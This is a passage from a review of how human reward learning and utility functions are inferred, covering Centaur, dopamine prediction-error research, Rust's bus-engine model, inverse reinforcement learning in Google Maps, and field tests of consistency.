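$$L_{\text{new}}-L=\alpha\,(\text{target}-L)$$

A graph of the change in $L$ against $L$ is then a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. A bend in the line means the learning rate depends on how strongly the subject already prefers one action. In the fitted networks, the learning rate changed in this way, and the tendency to repeat choices also varied with the subject's current state.

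*Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Understand Human Reward Learning* also found that networks predicted people's behaviour better than the best known cognitive model in a task with many possible choices, so the networks' advantage is not limited to tasks with only a few options. However, none of these networks contains a reward function, and they predict what a person will do next without attributing any preferences to that person. We can therefore use their success to judge how much the current models miss, but not to infer what people want.

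### Centaur

The most ambitious predictor, Centaur, covers many kinds of experiment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 on plain-language transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts include more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in gambles, bandit tasks, memory tasks, planning tasks and other tasks.

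The researchers held back a tenth of the participants from the training data and used Centaur to predict each of their choices from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They compared it with 14 models that cognitive scientists had built for particular tasks, including prospect theory and several reinforcement-learning models. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57% for the choice a person actually made. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one. The original language model, without the extra training, scored 0.58.

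The comparison wasn't quite even. Cognitive scientists usually fit specialised models to each person separately, but Binz and colleagues gave each model a single set of parameters for all participants, because they wanted to predict the behaviour of people whose data hadn't been used to fit it. Centaur's prompt contains the participant's earlier choices, so its predictions can adapt to that person during the session. Some of its lead may therefore come from adapting to individual differences.

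It also did well in experiments that were not in its training data. On the magic-carpet version of the two-step task, it scored 0.51, against 0.61 for a hybrid of model-based and model-free learning. On a bandit task with three options, it scored 0.42. The specialised model, which kept its parameters from a similar task with two options, scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 for random guessing. An agent architecture learned in one setting may therefore predict behaviour poorly in another.

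Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a simpler model of how people chose between two products on the basis of four experts' ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule predicted badly. The resulting model averages two rules of thumb, counting the positive ratings and trusting the best expert most, and it fitted as well as Centaur. They interpret this as evidence that people combine rules of thumb and don't add up weighted ratings. Yet their formula gives each rating a fixed weight, adds up the results and applies softmax choice, so it is equivalent to a utility function with different weights from the one they rejected. In this experiment, better weights were enough to eliminate Centaur's lead over a utility model.

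#### Criticism of Centaur

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a model that repeats the last choice. Suppose a participant picks one option for 50 trials, notices that the other has become better, and picks that one for the next 50. The model predicts nearly every choice correctly because it copies her previous one. When it generates the choices itself, it has only its own previous choice to copy, so it may never switch.

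When Centaur played alone, it often failed to behave like a person. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, some of its runs never adapted. In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur didn't reproduce this difference. It also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data, and a specialised model predicted human choices in that task better than Centaur did.

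These results partly conflict with those of Binz and colleagues, who had tested Centaur on the same exploration task. They reported that Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, and an agent can earn a human-like total without changing its strategy as people do. The first of Namazova and colleagues' tests also has a weakness, because it compared Centaur's choices with ones simulated from the standard learning model rather than real people's.

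Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur isn't a theory of the mind, because it proposes no mechanism. A real theory rules things out. They point out that no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or actions to become stronger because they go unrewarded, but Centaur could probably learn to predict data with either pattern. In other words, they suspect that its restrictiveness is close to zero. They add that nobody has given people the written versions of the experiments that Centaur receives, so the comparison between Centaur and people is based on different tasks.

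Binz and colleagues tried to show that Centaur fails on behaviour that isn't human. In a game where people had to predict another player, Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other player was a person and 35% of the time when the other player was an artificial agent. But participants in the original study had the same difficulty with artificial agents, so Centaur may have been imitating them. The test also doesn't show what would happen if someone trained Centaur on non-human data.

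Other researchers disagree about how far to trust Centaur. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls for carefully examining the model's training data before drawing conclusions from its performance. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable. It describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but still recommends checking them against new human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from 50 experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and the researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with real people. They report that theories from simulated data can carry over to humans, which suggests that Centaur's behaviour is realistic enough to be useful even if it is wrong in detail.

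Centaur is useful here mainly as a benchmark. It predicts behaviour better than the specialised models, which shows that they leave some predictable behaviour unexplained, at least when they use the same parameters for everyone. The unexplained part may still have to do with rewards, since a network that imitates people would also imitate whatever reward-seeking they do.

### Who supplies the reward

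In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decide what counts as a reward in the model and then estimate how people learn from it. An analyst who wants to recover people's values has to do the reverse, assuming how people learn and estimating what they find rewarding. Fitting a model to choices in a bandit task therefore jointly tests the learning rule, the choice rule and the assumption that participants want points.

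Eckstein and colleagues paid their participants 12 pounds an hour with no performance bonus, so someone who pressed keys at random would have earned just as much. Almost everyone still scored better than chance. They may have wanted to do well, to follow the instructions or to pass the time, but the model represents all three motives with the same number of points.

The design also doesn't reveal how much participants care about the points, because choices alone don't separate the scale of the rewards from the inverse temperature. A participant who badly wants points but chooses erratically can look the same as one who hardly wants them but chooses carefully.

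Outside the laboratory, people don't get a score after each decision. A woman who moves to another city for a job may find out only years later whether it was worth it, and she has to judge for herself which of the events since then should count. The learning rules that researchers have fitted take a numerical reward as given, so they don't describe how she arrives at one.

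## Evidence from the brain

In learning experiments, researchers infer values and prediction errors from people's choices. Neuroscientists can look for the same quantities in the brain while an animal or person learns. The best-known match involves dopamine. Small groups of neurons in the midbrain release this chemical in other regions, mainly the striatum, which helps select actions.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

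Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used a learning algorithm from computer science to explain electrode recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. When the monkeys received an unexpected drop of fruit juice, the neurons fired a brief burst. After a light or a sound had preceded the juice many times, they fired this burst in response to the cue and no longer to the juice. If the cue came but the juice did not, their firing fell below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

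The algorithm, temporal-difference learning, revises the value of each state as soon as the next one arrives:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\beta V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad V_{\text{new}}(s_t)=V(s_t)+\alpha\,\delta_t$$

The error $\delta_t$ has the same role as the bracketed term in Q-learning, but it uses the values of states instead of actions. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and discounting over a few seconds is negligible. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the state just before it has a value of about 0.

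| Event | Reward | Value of next state | Value of previous state | Error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Cue, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice, after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Missing juice, after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

Learning moves the error backwards in time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first drop raises the value of the moment just before it to 0.1. On the next trial, reaching that moment is slightly better than expected, so the moment before it gains some value too. Over many trials the value spreads back to the cue, where it stops because nothing predicts the cue.

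The most informative results are that the neurons did not burst when expected juice arrived and fired less than usual when it failed to arrive, because neurons that simply responded to pleasant things would fire at every drop. According to *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, later recordings in monkeys matched the formula quantitatively, and very briefly stimulating or inhibiting likely dopamine neurons in rats was enough to restore learning. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes a way the signal could change behaviour, in which the dopamine that follows an unexpected reward strengthens connections in the striatum that were active just before it.

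### Dopamine and learning in people

In 2006, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues tested the causal role of dopamine in human learning. They gave some healthy volunteers levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, and others haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The volunteers then learned which of two symbols was more likely to win them a pound, and which of two others was less likely to lose them one. The levodopa group chose the better winning symbol more often than the haloperidol group, but the two groups avoided losses about equally well. In brain scans, the striatum responded more strongly to prediction errors about gains in the levodopa group. When the researchers represented this stronger response as a larger reward in a standard learning model, the model reproduced the difference in choices.

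The study shows that dopamine affects how people learn from gains or how they use what they have learned. It doesn't show that levodopa made people want money more, because valuing the money more and having a higher inverse temperature can produce the same choices.

### A range of predictions

In the standard model, all dopamine neurons share one prediction, the average future reward. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues re-examined recordings from mice that had received reward drops of seven sizes in random order. They found that each neuron had its own switching point, the drop size above which it fired a burst and below which it paused. Neurons with high switching points also reacted more strongly to positive prediction errors than to negative ones.

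The researchers explained this by distributional reinforcement learning, in which each unit has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A unit that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at the prediction $V$ where the two kinds of error balance:

$$3\,(10-V)=V,\quad\text{so}\quad V=7.5$$

A unit with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and an unbiased unit settles at the average, 5. Together the units encode the spread of possible rewards as well as the average. Dabney and colleagues roughly reconstructed the range of drop sizes from the neurons' responses.

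An agent that learns only average rewards can be cautious about risk only if its reward function is curved, but an agent that learns the whole distribution of rewards can have a linear reward function and still be cautious because of its choice rule. So when someone avoids a gamble, an analyst can't assume that the caution comes from their utility function.

### Learning backwards from rewards

Temporal-difference learning works forwards, estimating how much reward will follow a cue. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals instead work backwards from a reward to its cause. When something important happens, the animal checks its memory for cues that preceded the event more often than chance would predict. On this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

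Bayes' rule can turn this backward knowledge into a forecast:

$$p(\text{reward}|\text{cue})=p(\text{cue}|\text{reward})\,\frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}$$

Suppose a tone sounds 20 times in an hour and juice arrives 10 times, 8 of them just after the tone. The tone precedes 80% of the juice deliveries, and there are half as many deliveries as tones, so the chance of juice after a tone is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

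Because this model also reproduces many of the classic findings, Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. They measured dopamine in the mouse nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for reward prediction errors was strongest. In the simplest test, mice new to the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The standard theory predicts that the dopamine response to the sugar should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there, but it rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so a growing taste for sugar can't easily explain the rise.

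Another test permanently lengthened the wait between a tone and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds. Discounting should have lowered the tone's value and the dopamine response to it. The mice learned to lick later, but their dopamine response didn't change significantly. In the last test, two cues came before the reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Their temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but every mouse learned.

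All eleven results favoured the backward model over the usual versions of temporal-difference learning. Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every version, because a theorist can choose which states the animal distinguishes, and with a rich enough set of states almost any response can be modelled as a prediction error.

#### The defenders' reply

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, answered with an experiment on extra rewards. Mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time. One group then began to receive extra water without warning, while a second group received the same amount of extra water after a new odour. In both groups, the share of rewards that followed odour A fell from 100% to half, so a purely backward measure would be the same for both. But licking after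 odour A decreased only in the group with unannounced water, and the dopamine response to the odour fell much more in that group.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this if waiting between trials is a state with its own value. When water may arrive unannounced, waiting becomes more valuable, so odour A is a smaller improvement over waiting. If the odour has a value of 0.75 and the value of waiting rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the prediction error at the odour falls from 0.65 to 0.35.

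The explanation depends on how the mouse represents the wait. A version that assumes the mouse keeps perfect time wrongly predicts a fall in both groups. To avoid relying on a convenient choice of states, Qian and colleagues also trained neural networks by temporal-difference learning, and the networks developed states similar to those in their best hand-built model. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the theory can fit anything, though it doesn't explain all of Jeong and colleagues' results.

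*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a reply from supporters of the backward model, suggests that mice may treat two odours that lead to the same water as partly equivalent. Every cued reward would then still follow a familiar kind of cue, which would preserve the response to odour A.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) presents a further challenge. Mice that heard a tone and received sugar water about once a minute needed 94 trials on average to learn the connection. Mice with ten minutes between trials needed about 9, so both groups took roughly the same total time. This pattern held for gaps from 30 seconds to 10 minutes but not for gaps of an hour, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

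The backward model implies this rule because it updates its associations only when a reward arrives and has to weigh them over the same period as its other estimates. Standard temporal-difference models leave the learning rate as a free constant. When Burke and colleagues added the rule to such a model, the modified model fitted the licking almost as well as the backward model did. However, the modified model still took longer to learn when trials were further apart, and it didn't reproduce the dopamine response to the tone after learning.

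The dispute remains open, and nearly all the recent evidence comes from mice in very simple tasks. Both sides describe an animal that learns what leads to reward, so resolving it either way would not show that people lack a reward function. But if learning depends on the spacing of rewards, an analyst who assumes a person has a fixed learning rate will misread that person's behaviour whenever rewards become rarer or more frequent.

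### Dopamine signals about actions and neutral events

Some dopamine signals seem to have little to do with reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes mice that went to a port on the left or right depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. In the ventral striatum, the lower front part that includes the nucleus accumbens, dopamine rose after rewards and dipped when a reward failed to come. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site. Rewards larger or smaller than expected made no significant difference there.

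Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, although the movement was the same. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in this region during choices to one side, the mice gradually chose that side more often. They didn't seek out places where they received the stimulation, which suggests it wasn't pleasant in itself.

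Collins's model of human learning requires this kind of signal, because its habit process strengthens actions whether or not they are correct. In simulations, Greenstreet and colleagues found that such a process can't learn the task alone, but speeds up learning when a value-based process guides the early choices. Switching off the tail in trained mice impaired their performance, so the habit system had apparently taken over much of the control. The mouse experiments make a reward-free habit process more plausible, though they don't show that Collins is right about people.

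Dopamine also responds to surprises that have no value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. The signal correlated with errors in predicting these cues. Artificial bursts of dopamine in the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* helped rats learn which events went together without making the earlier cues valuable. A planning agent needs this kind of knowledge, so the findings are compatible with model-based reinforcement learning. But they mean that a dopamine response to something does not by itself show that the animal finds it rewarding.

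### From a learning signal to a utility function

William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz found the closest match between dopamine and utility. In 2014 they used two monkeys' choices between gambles to estimate each monkey's utility function for juice. The curves grew steeper at first and flattened for larger amounts, and they predicted how the monkeys valued new gambles. Dopamine responses to juice followed the same curves and were larger where a little more juice added more utility. This is good evidence that a utility function estimated from choices can correspond to activity in the brain.

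A utility function for one good is narrower than a utility function in the full sense, which would rank juice, friendship and a career on one scale and keep the ranking stable across situations. Recordings of prediction errors can show that the brain uses expectations about reward to learn, but they can't establish such a ranking, because the same learning mechanism would work with several reward functions or with one that keeps changing.

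An animal that learns from reward does not necessarily maximise it either. Suppose a woman is a Q-learner who always picks the option with the highest learned value, and untried options have a learned value of 0. If an ordinary evening brings her a reward of 3 and a drug she has never taken would bring 10, she never tries the drug and so misses most of the reward available to her.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a more general argument in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system that learns this way may come to want the things that brought reward, such as a finished task or a friend's company, without wanting the reward signal itself. If it can plan, it may even avoid some rewards. The woman may refuse the drug because she foresees that taking it would make her care less about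 everything else.

Critics answer that this depends on incomplete exploration. If a learner often meets situations where pursuing reward yields slightly more reward than pursuing anything else, training should favour the pursuit of reward. They also consider people weak evidence for Turner's claim about machines, because much besides reinforcement learning shapes human goals. For example, a fear of death or a wish for one's children to succeed doesn't obviously come from a reward signal. Others reply that the innate reward function may be complicated enough to include such concerns, and that an agent with a learned model of the world and some fixed reflexes is still a reinforcement-learning agent.

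For people, the point about exploration supports Turner, because nobody lives long enough to try every source of reward, and trying some would be fatal. The critics' doubt about the analogy fits the evidence that habits and neutral events also guide behaviour. Either way, an analyst shouldn't assume that a person's goals are whatever her reward system responds to.

### Where reward comes from

An apple gives a person a taste and some sugar, and her brain has to turn these into a reward. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the reward paradox in *Where does value come from?* Evolution may have fixed the reward for sweetness or warmth, but the same hamburger is worth less to someone who is full, nervous before an exam or vegetarian.

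They suggest that people try to reach set points, which are desired levels of food, water, money, health or moral worth. Reward is then the reduction in the distance $D$ between a person's current state and her set points:

$$r_t=D_t-D_{t+1}$$

Suppose a woman is 3 units short of food and 6 units short of water. Her straight-line distance from her set points is $\sqrt{3^2+6^2}\approx 6.7$. A unit of water reduces it by about 0.9 and a unit of food by about 0.4, so she drinks. After four units of water, another would reduce the distance by about 0.4 and a unit of food by about 0.8, so she eats, even though her set points haven't changed.

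Juechems and Summerfield contrast reaching set points with maximising reward, but the two coincide when the set points are fixed. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\beta^{t-1}D_t$$

The agent cannot change its starting distance $D_0$, so it earns the most reward by staying as close as possible to its set points on average, with the near future counting more. It has a utility function, provided that its state includes variables such as hunger and thirst.

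The harder part of their proposal is that people form new set points. A runner who finishes her first marathon may start aiming for a faster time. If she does, her utility function has changed, and the formula doesn't predict her new goal.

### Reward, learned value and considered desire

Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, distinguishes several senses of what a person values. A person's reward function is her innate disposition to treat some stimuli, such as food, injury or some kinds of company, as good or bad for the purpose of learning. She acquires learned values through experience, for things such as ice cream or a particular friend. Her desires, intentions and judgments about what is good are distinct from both. A smoker may get a reward from nicotine, have a high learned value for the cigarette after dinner, and still want to quit.

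The reward function has the advantage of being basic, because a person's other values depend on it and on her circumstances. Butlin argues that a life rich in innate rewards would contain food, good relationships and little suffering. If progress in learning is also rewarding, as some psychologists and computer scientists believe, such a life would also contain knowledge and achievement.

However, the brain generates its own reward signals. If a life is scored by these signals, direct brain stimulation could give it a very high score, though many philosophers would not consider it a good life. Butlin also points out that people seem to learn values through more than one system. If those systems respond to different rewards, a person has no single reward function.

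Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, favours an account in which human values are learned concepts, which the brain forms from situations that brought reward and which people then value for their own sake. He suggests that the brain encodes these values partly as pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Such feelings depend on the state of the body, as a value function should. For example, rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats short of salt want it even before they have tasted it in that condition. Feelings also spread from one situation to another, so someone assaulted on a street may later feel fear at the thought of walking there.

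That last example also shows the weakness of using learned values as a utility function. The street matters to her only because of what might happen on it. If she learns that the attacker is in prison, the street's value should recover, although what she ultimately cares about hasn't changed. A learned value combines what someone cares about with her beliefs about how to get it, while a utility function over outcomes should contain only what she cares about.

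Sotala partly avoids this by focusing on what people like, because the brain processes wanting and liking differently and people can crave things they don't enjoy. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Knowing what the smoker likes doesn't settle his case either, since he may enjoy every cigarette and still want to quit. An analyst might learn from brain recordings how strongly he expects to enjoy the next one, but not whether that enjoyment should outweigh his wish to stop.

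## Behaviour outside the laboratory

Little usually depends on what people do in an experiment. A family deciding whether to keep a child in school has far more at stake, and so does a manager deciding how long to run a bus engine. Records of such decisions also show people pursuing their own goals rather than an experimenter's points. But researchers who use these records have to guess what people knew, what they expected and which options they considered, whereas an experimenter controls what participants are told.

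In research on professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, they could use the direction of serves to estimate what players believed about their chances. They argue that professionals serve suboptimally because these beliefs are distorted. An analyst who assumed the beliefs were correct would have to explain the same serves differently, perhaps by a preference for one side of the court.

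### A manager and his bus engines

The classic example of dynamic discrete choice is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), a study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep the engine or replace it. Rust analysed ten years of monthly records on 104 buses. He preferred these records to laboratory data because Zurcher had over 20 years of experience and good reason to decide well if he valued his job.

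The state in the model is the mileage $x$ since the last replacement, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. An engine costs more to run as it ages. Running costs include maintenance, fuel, insurance and the goodwill that the company loses when a bus breaks down. In the simplest version they rise in proportion to mileage, and a replacement costs a fixed amount $R$:

$$r(x,\text{keep})=-c\,x,\qquad r(x,\text{replace})=-R$$

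A replacement also sets the mileage back to zero, which saves money only in later months. Zurcher therefore has to compare

$$Q(x,\text{keep})=-c\,x+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,V(x+j),\qquad Q(x,\text{replace})=-R+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,V(j)$$

where $j$ is the distance the bus covers during the month and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible distances.

To estimate $c$ and $R$, the analyst starts with trial values and solves the Bellman equation by computer. The solution gives a probability of replacement at every mileage. The analyst then works out how probable the model makes the actual records:

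$$L=\prod_t \pi(a_t|x_t)\,p(x_{t+1}|x_t,a_t)$$

Suppose the model gives an engine a 2% chance of being replaced this month. Zurcher keeps it, and the bus moves up one 5,000-mile step, which happens in about 60% of months. The probability of that month's outcome is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 0.59. The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all buses and months, then tries other values of $c$ and $R$ until the product is as large as possible. Each new pair of values requires solving the whole planning problem again.

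*Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) repeated the estimation for the 37 buses from 1975. The best-fitting value of $R$ was about 10.1, and monthly running costs rose by about 0.0023 for every 5,000 miles on the engine. These numbers have no natural unit, but Zurcher had told Rust that replacing an engine in these buses cost about 7,500 dollars, which gives the scale that was missing in the earlier examples. One unit is therefore worth about 750 dollars, and an engine with 200,000 miles costs about 68 dollars a month more to run than a new one.

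Engines for the newer buses cost about a quarter more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust concluded that the newer buses' running costs must rise faster. This follows if Zurcher was minimising costs, but Rust had no data on maintenance costs or breakdowns to check it against.

#### Did he plan ahead?

The study became famous for its method, but it also tested whether Zurcher looked beyond the current month. Rust fitted a planning model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and a short-sighted model with a discount factor of 0, and reported that the data clearly rejected the short-sighted one. According to Ferrall, the evidence for the 1975 buses was weaker than this suggests. If Zurcher were short-sighted, a difference in fit as large as the one Rust found would arise by chance about 5% of the time, or 8% after Ferrall reprocessed the raw mileage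 data. The 4,292 monthly observations were only about five times as probable under the planning model as under the short-sighted one. The later data release for *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* covers all six original tests and describes the differences as modest.

The short-sighted model fits almost as well because an analyst can fit it with different costs. A manager who ignored the future would have little reason to buy a new engine unless running the old one for a single month cost nearly as much. An analyst who assumes the manager was short-sighted must therefore infer enormous running costs from the same replacements that a planner would make to save 68 dollars a month. The analyst can learn little about Zurcher's costs from ten years of his expert decisions without first settling how far ahead he looked.

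### Random-looking choices

Zurcher replaced one engine from the 1975 group after 121,300 miles and another after 387,300. If he had looked only at mileage and always minimised costs, he would have replaced all engines of the same type at the same point. Under a model with those two assumptions, the records therefore have zero probability, whatever the costs.

Rust attributed the variation to things that Zurcher saw and the analyst did not. The economist Fedor Iskhakov, who teaches the model, notes that Zurcher could observe many attributes of each bus that came into the shop. A strange noise might have made him replace one engine early, for example. In the model, each action therefore has an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$ that only the manager sees, and he picks the action with the highest total:

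$$a=\arg\max_{b}\left[Q(x,b)+\varepsilon(b)\right]$$

If these extra rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices the analyst sees follow the softmax rule exactly. The model also assumes that this month's hidden factors don't help predict next month's. That is unrealistic for an engine, because a worn part doesn't repair itself. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and explain that economists adopt them mainly to keep the computation manageable.

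Computer scientists derived almost the same model in a different way. Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the analyst lists features of behaviour that may matter, such as the number of kilometres a driver travels on motorways. Many policies would produce the observed average of every feature. The analyst chooses the most random of them, to avoid assuming anything beyond the data. This policy follows the softmax rule, and its reward function is a weighted sum of the features.

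Rawat and Rust show that an economist who maximises the likelihood of the same choices ends up with the same weights. For each weight $\theta_k$, the likelihood changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial \theta_k}=\text{observed total of feature }k-\text{total expected under the model}$$

If drivers average 2 km on motorways and the model's drivers average 3 km, the analyst lowers the reward for motorways. The search stops when the two averages match, the condition Ziebart and colleagues started from.

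A third reading treats the randomness as error. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the agent plans as though it will always take the best action, but sometimes fails to. Suppose two actions both have a value of 0 and the inverse temperature is 1. An agent that expects hidden factors to favour one of them values the choice at ln 2, or about 0.69, because it can pick whichever looks better at the time. An agent that doesn't foresee its own errors values the choice at 0. Only the first agent would give something up to keep a second option open, so the two readings can predict different behaviour even though both use a softmax formula.

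### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model has 360 million parameters, according to Rawat and Rust. Its states are 200 million road segments, and its actions are turns. Each segment has a negative reward that depends on its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and other properties. The agent stops receiving these negative rewards when it reaches its destination. Since the same rewards must apply to every destination, the model is much more restricted than a list of the turns people usually take.

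The 16 to 24% improvement in route quality is a relative increase in the share of trips where the traveller took exactly the recommended route. For car trips worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% with the older method, which combined travel time with hand-set penalties, to 49.6% with the learned rewards. This is the 16% improvement, and the 24% is for two-wheelers in a smaller set of metropolitan areas. About half of the car trips still differed from the recommendation somewhere, although many of these differences may have been small.

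The study also provides a rare comparison of planners on field data. In the metropolitan areas, a simple reward function matched 42.4% of car trips when the researchers assumed that drivers always take the best route, and 45.2% when they assumed softmax choice. With the most flexible reward function, the figures were 46.8% and 50.1%. Allowing for some randomness helped in both cases, but a more flexible reward function helped more. Another version, in which drivers choose randomly for a limited number of turns and then follow the best route to the end, did about as well as softmax throughout.

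These results show that a planner with learned rewards can reproduce more of people's routes than a sensible hand-written rule. Success was measured by agreement with past behaviour rather than satisfaction, so we can't conclude that travellers were better off. A driver may avoid a road because she dislikes it or because she has never heard of it, and the model gives the road a low reward either way. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some were probably following the app's earlier advice.

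### Forecasting a policy before it starts

A reward function can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict poorly when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust point out that the trivial reward $\ln\pi(a|s)$, the log-probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, generally predicts the wrong behaviour once actions have different consequences. The most demanding test of a model is therefore to estimate it without data on a policy change and then compare its forecast with what people did.

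Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published the standard example in 2006. In the late 1990s, the Mexican government began paying poor rural families whose children attended school, and chose at random which villages would receive the payments first. Todd and Wolpin built a model in which parents decide each year whether their children go to school or work, and whether to have another child. They estimated the model using only data from before the payments began.

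Nobody in those data had received a subsidy, so Todd and Wolpin predicted its effect from how parents responded to differences in children's wages, which varied between children and places. This works because a child who goes to school gives up a wage. If a child could earn 100 pesos and the government pays 60 for attendance, going to school costs the family 40 pesos in lost income, much as if the child could earn only 40 and there were no subsidy. The predicted effects on schooling were similar to those the experiment found. Todd and Wolpin also used the model to find a payment schedule that would increase schooling more at a similar cost.

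This is good evidence that the model captured something stable about parents' decisions, since a summary of past attendance could not have produced the forecast. But the method depends on parents treating a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago tested this in 2012 with a different model of the same programme. They found that the subsidy had a larger effect than an equal change in wages, so in their model a forecast from wages alone would have been too low. Parents may have seen the payment as a message that school mattered, or mothers may have had more control over the subsidy than over the child's earnings. Either explanation would require a reward function that depends on more than the family's total income.

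More recently, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) tested a model of readers of serial fiction that uses the text of each chapter as part of the state. In their model, a reader weighs the cost of the next chapter against the enjoyment of that chapter and of the ones it leads to. To separate the two kinds of enjoyment, they assumed that giving up the story has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust report that the model, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment. The model also suggests that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping chapters and giving weaker ones away, because readers who have to pay for a weak chapter may stop there.

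### Groceries and the money pump

Tests of consistency ask less of field data, because they don't require a model of planning. Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum applied them in 2011 to the food purchases of 494 American households. They measured each contradiction by the money that a trader could make from it. For purchases $x^1,\dots,x^n$ that form a cycle of revealed preferences, with $x^{n+1}=x^1$, the money pump index is

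$$\text{MPI}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}p^t\cdot(x^t-x^{t+1})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}p^t\cdot x^t}$$

On each of two occasions, the shopper spent 10 on a bundle that would have cost 8 on the other. A trader who knew her habits could buy each bundle when it cost 8 and sell it to her when it cost 10. He would make 4 from her total spending of 20, so the index is 20%.

About four fifths of the households contradicted themselves at least once, but the average index was only about 6%. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent. Most people in budget experiments also made contradictory choices that wasted little money. The household data are weaker evidence, though, because supermarket prices may vary too little to expose large contradictions.

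A shopper with stable tastes can also produce a contradiction, for example by filling her cupboard when coffee is cheap and buying none the next week. The test treats each purchase as if she drank the coffee at once, whereas a sequential model would include the amount in the cupboard as part of the state. Grouping purchases over several weeks reduces this problem, but seasonal tastes and changes in who eats at home can still look like contradictions.

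### Learning from likes

None of these studies tests how people learn from rewards as they arrive. Social media make such a test possible because every post receives a public count of likes. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on several platforms. They asked whether people adjust the time between posts like a learner trying to get the most likes for the least effort.

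Their model draws on a theory of how quickly animals should act for a reward. Posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means going without likes. If $C$ is the cost of effort and $R$ is the average rate of reward, waiting for a time $\tau$ has a total cost of

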